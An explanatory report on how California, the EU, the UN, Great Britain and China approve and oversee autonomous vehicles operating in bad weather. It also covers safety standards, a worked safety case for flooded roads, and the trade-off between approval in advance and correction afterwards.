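Companies need a permit to deploy self-driving cars in California, and robotaxi operators must also meet the requirements of the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to Inside Global Tech. The DMV adopted new permit rules on 28 April 2026. They apply only to automation Levels 3 to 5, so they don't cover Tesla's supervised system.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to identify the conditions in which its cars cannot drive reliably, including bad weather. The company must explain how the cars detect weather that requires them to stop, and how they react outside their operating limits. It must also certify that the cars are designed so that they cannot drive themselves outside those limits. On the icy bridge, that safeguard would depend on how well the car could tell ice from water.

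The DMV approves a complete application if the company's testing satisfies the department that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The department reads a description of the safety case and can consult outside experts. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that companies must describe how their evidence supports the case but need not submit all of it, because the full evidence may be highly technical and very long. However, a reviewer who sees a summary of the flood tests may not notice that they all took place on slow roads.

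Companies must also log at least 100,000 test miles with cars or other light vehicles before starting driverless commercial service, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's guide. If one mile in 100,000 has freezing rain, that distance includes about one mile of it. The miles must come from throughout the intended operating limits, but the rule sets no minimum for each kind of weather. Heavy lorries need a million test miles, and the wording on their tests with a safety driver is stricter, requiring them to take place "in all conditions" in which the system is meant to operate.

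A company that wants to remove a weather restriction from its permit needs new approval, an updated safety case and, for light vehicles, another 25,000 test miles. The list of seven changes that need approval does not include new software. Because a permit has no expiry date, it can cover dozens of software versions, any of which might drive worse in snow than the version the DMV considered.

Another provision bars manufacturers from letting a privately owned car drive itself until the car has installed the available safety and map updates. Owners therefore cannot put off a repair and keep using self-driving, but the whole fleet is also more likely to run the same version, including any gap an update introduced. Manufacturers must fully validate an update before releasing it, and they may release it in stages but are not required to.

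### Takeovers that no longer count

California used to require test operators to report every time a car left self-driving mode. The DMV dropped this requirement because the reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and gave little insight into safety. The new test reports cover only takeovers that follow a "system failure", which the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably.

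That definition may leave out some of the most useful evidence about weather. A camera blinded by fog probably counts, because the definition includes degraded performance. But software that mistakes ice for water has not malfunctioned in the usual sense, so if a safety driver takes over to slow the car before an icy bridge, the takeover might never appear in a report. Companies also report hard braking and immobilised driverless cars, so the DMV would probably learn about a taxi stuck in a flood.

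### Two minutes to redirect a fleet

California's DMV can restrict a self-driving car service without shutting it down. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather conditions among the restrictions the agency can impose. For instance, the DMV could allow a company only twenty cars in a district when freezing rain is forecast.

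The department also has the much blunter power to immediately suspend vehicles that are under an open federal recall of their driving system. Waymo's flooded-road recall covered almost its whole fleet and still had no public final remedy in late November, so the rule seems to allow the DMV to stop nearly all of Waymo's cars in California. The DMV has not done so, and stopping them on dry days would have done little for safety. But the power gives companies a reason to hesitate before declaring a defect.

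From July 2026, companies also have to certify that they will redirect their fleets within two minutes of an emergency official's message closing an area. At the icy bridges, 0.4 crashes would be expected in two minutes, compared with 9 in 45 minutes. But the limit covers only the time between the official's message and the company's instruction to its fleet, so some cars may still be in the area after two minutes. Cars inside the area are also supposed to leave, which may be a mistake for a taxi on a dry street surrounded by flooded ones.

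### The freeway restriction of 11 November 2026

California used its power to limit part of a service when the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The ban concerned construction zones, not weather. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV imposed the ban on 11 November, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets the same day.

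The California DMV banned Waymo's robotaxis from freeways after incidents in construction zones in November, although nobody had been hurt. It could do so because its definition of an imminent hazard requires only a substantial likelihood of severe injury if it waits for an investigation to finish. The department noted that Waymo had already taken corrective action over similar incidents in May. The ban will stay until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Meanwhile, the company can still operate on city streets, where it provides more than half a million trips a week, as reported in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

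A similar restriction could keep a fleet off fast roads during flood warnings while the company repairs its software. But if the regulator again took six days to act, the first storm would be over. The company and the local emergency services have to stop the cars during that storm.

### Approval in Europe and the new UN rules

In the EU, a manufacturer needs approval for a type of vehicle before selling it. The Commission's 2022 regulation on automated driving, which originally covered vehicles built in small series, requires measurable operating limits and lists rain, snow and fog among the conditions a system must recognise. The approval authority and its technical experts examine the company's safety management and evidence, and carry out or witness tests. A change that affects the approval has to go back to the authority, so an important software update gets more outside review than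 in California.

The UN rules extend this approach to more countries. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted them as two texts on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Neither text had automatic legal force at the end of that year.

UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the draft on 30 July, which started a six-month period for objections. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will enter into force when that period ends. The other text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for a group that includes the US and takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. Canada also has to pass domestic rules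 first, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*.

Both texts rely on a safety case. A company must combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and monitor its cars after release. UN News (2026) reports that simulators must meet strict credibility criteria. Those criteria could help with simulated weather, provided an auditor asks for a comparison with real rain, fog or ice. Sidley describes the approach as safety assurance instead of explicit performance metrics, so the strength of the weather evidence will depend heavily on what each authority asks for. Official guidance on the rules went to the forum in November, but it does not create new obligations.

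Bennett Jones also reports that the driving system must be as safe as a careful, competent human driver and may not use learning that changes the software while the car is driving. The ban is sensible, since an authority cannot assess software that keeps changing. It also means that cars with the same approved version will keep the same gaps until the next update.

### Great Britain and China

Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle will need government authorisation before it can legally drive itself. It must be able to do so safely and legally in the places and circumstances the authorisation specifies, which can include limits on weather. The safety principles for judging this must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A company takes legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the Act provides for inspectors who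 investigate incidents without having to assign blame.

Most of this was not yet operating at the end of 2026. The government plans to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027, and to allow earlier pilots of driverless taxis and buses under separate permits. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to ease deployment in the UK as well.

In China, four ministries started a national pilot scheme in November 2023. A manufacturer and the operator of the cars apply through a city, define the conditions the system is designed for, and go through tests and a safety assessment before a trial on limited roads. Cities also issue their own permits. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China told a UN session in January 2026 that its national regulation would build on the UN draft with more detailed provisions. These could include specific weather tests, which the UN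 approach leaves largely to the company and the authority. Chinese regulators can also restrict the whole industry quickly, as they did when they suspended new licences after the Wuhan outage.

### What the standards add

Three voluntary standards help companies prepare the evidence that regulators want. California does not require any of them. The DMV says no single overarching standard exists, so a company has to state which standards it used.

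ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Engineers following it classify situations by whether they are known and whether the system is dangerous in them. They try to make known dangers acceptably rare and to find unknown ones. Clear ice is an unknown danger until a test car slides on it. The engineers can then improve the software or exclude ice from the operating limits. California's rules similarly suggest that a safety case describe how testing covers both "known unsafe and unknown unsafe scenarios".

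ISO 34503 provides a vocabulary for describing operating limits in terms of fixed surroundings (such as road type), the environment (such as rain and light) and moving elements (such as traffic). A company can then write "rain up to 10 millimetres per hour on roads up to 40 miles per hour" instead of "moderate rain". Precise limits are easier to test, but a rainfall limit does not keep cars out of floodwater, because an underpass can stay flooded for an hour after the rain stops. The company needs a separate limit for the depth of water on the road.

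UL 4600 is a standard for safety cases. It lists many hazards and common mistakes for the company to consider, and it calls for an independent assessment of the safety case. The company must also choose measurements that would show, after release, if part of the safety case is wrong. The standard does not set a required number of miles or a pass mark.

### A safety case for flooded roads

Suppose a company wants to argue that its taxis pose no unreasonable risk on flooded roads. It might divide the argument like this:

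| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The operating limits exclude water deeper than 15 centimetres | A written definition |
| Weather restrictions close 95% of flooded roads before a taxi arrives | Two years of rain gauge and road records |
| A taxi that reaches deep water fails to stop at most 1% of the time | 300 track runs without a failure |
| The company will notice if any of this is wrong | Fleet monitoring |

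By the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure support the 1% figure with 95% confidence. The company multiplies 5% by 1% and concludes that a taxi will drive into at most one in 2,000 flooded roads.

The multiplication is the weakest step because it assumes that the floods the restrictions miss are no harder for the car than those on the track, when they are probably much harder. A cloudburst that arrives before the forecast may bring fast, muddy water at night, while the test basin held still water under good light. If taxis drive into half of the floods that the restrictions miss, they drive into 5% × 50%, or one flooded road in 40, which is fifty times the company's figure.

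A car can also meet a claim as worded and still be unsafe. If the company had claimed only that its taxis detect deep water and slow down, a car with the San Antonio defect could have passed every test, because it detected the water and slowed down before driving in. An assessor would have to ask whether slowing down is enough on a fast road.

Monitoring can also be falsely reassuring, because two years without a taxi in a flood may mean either that the restrictions work or that no severe storm came. UL 4600's measurements help most if the company tracks something more frequent than accidents, such as each time a taxi encounters water on a road that the restrictions had left open. Five such reports in one wet week would cast doubt on the 95% figure long before a taxi was swept away.

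### Is there a limit on how many cars can fail together?

None of these regimes is known to limit how many vehicles may fail in one event, though several cover part of the problem. A US recall applies to every car with the same defect. California's safety case can include the expected fleet size, and companies have to describe what their cars do if they lose contact with the operator, which is relevant to a stop like Wuhan's.

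Safety targets usually concern average risk. The EU regulation gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 16 hours a day covers about 23 million hours a year, so the target allows about 2.3 deaths a year, or 23 in ten years. Averaged over ten years, the fleet would meet the target whether those 23 deaths were spread evenly or all happened in one ice storm.

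A regulator could cover the second case by also requiring the company to estimate, in its safety case, how many of its cars could meet the same hazard before it stopped them, and how many would crash. For the icy bridges, with 10 crossings a minute, a 2% chance of a crash on each crossing and 15 minutes to halt the fleet, the estimate is 3 crashes. If the regulator considered that too many, the company could run fewer cars in freezing weather or halt them faster. The 2% would be a guess until somebody tested the cars on ice, but the company would at least have to justify it.

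### Approve first or correct afterwards?

The main argument against approval in advance is that delay leads to deaths. Suppose a fleet would drive 100 million miles a year with 1 injury crash per million miles, while the human drivers it replaces have 4. Holding the fleet back for a year would mean 300 more injury crashes. The storm on the icy bridges, with 1,000 crossings, would cause about 20, so it would take 15 such storms to cause as many injury crashes as one year's delay.

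Proving safety can also take a long time, which Kalra and Paddock estimate at 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars. Small changes may take longer too. Covington warns that manufacturers may have to allow time for regulators when they make operational or technical changes. A company that must wait for permission to add a new type of car may keep the old one on the road longer.

The case for requiring approval before release is that fixing problems afterwards depends on getting a small warning first. Regulators can reasonably expect one when failures are scattered, but a fleet with shared software may have no crashes in five storms and sixty in the next. The argument against delay also assumes that the company is right about its safety record. If the fleet actually has 5 injury crashes per million miles, releasing it a year early causes 100 extra crashes.

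A cluster of crashes can also cause delay. Baidu's service in Wuhan was shut for about four months after an outage that injured nobody. If a bad storm led to a four-month shutdown of the fleet in the example, and its passengers went back to driving themselves, there would be about 100 extra injury crashes, five times as many as the storm caused.

A regulator could resolve much of this dispute by approving the service and its weather limits separately. The company could start at once in ordinary weather and stay off the roads in freezing rain until it had evidence from real ice. Suppose a cautious restriction cuts the fleet's driving by 1%, nearly all of it on days that turn out to be harmless. That would lead to about 3 extra injury crashes a year. If the bad storm comes once every two years, the restriction could prevent up to 10 a year on average. The actual number prevented would be smaller,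 since some passengers would drive themselves over the same bridges and the forecast would miss some storms.

Separate approval helps less with weather that nobody has thought to exclude. An official examining Waymo's cars in 2022 might well have asked about rain but not how they would handle a flooded lane on a 40 mph road. For such gaps, approval in advance is not much better than correction afterwards, and the harm depends on how many cars are on the road and how quickly the company can stop them.
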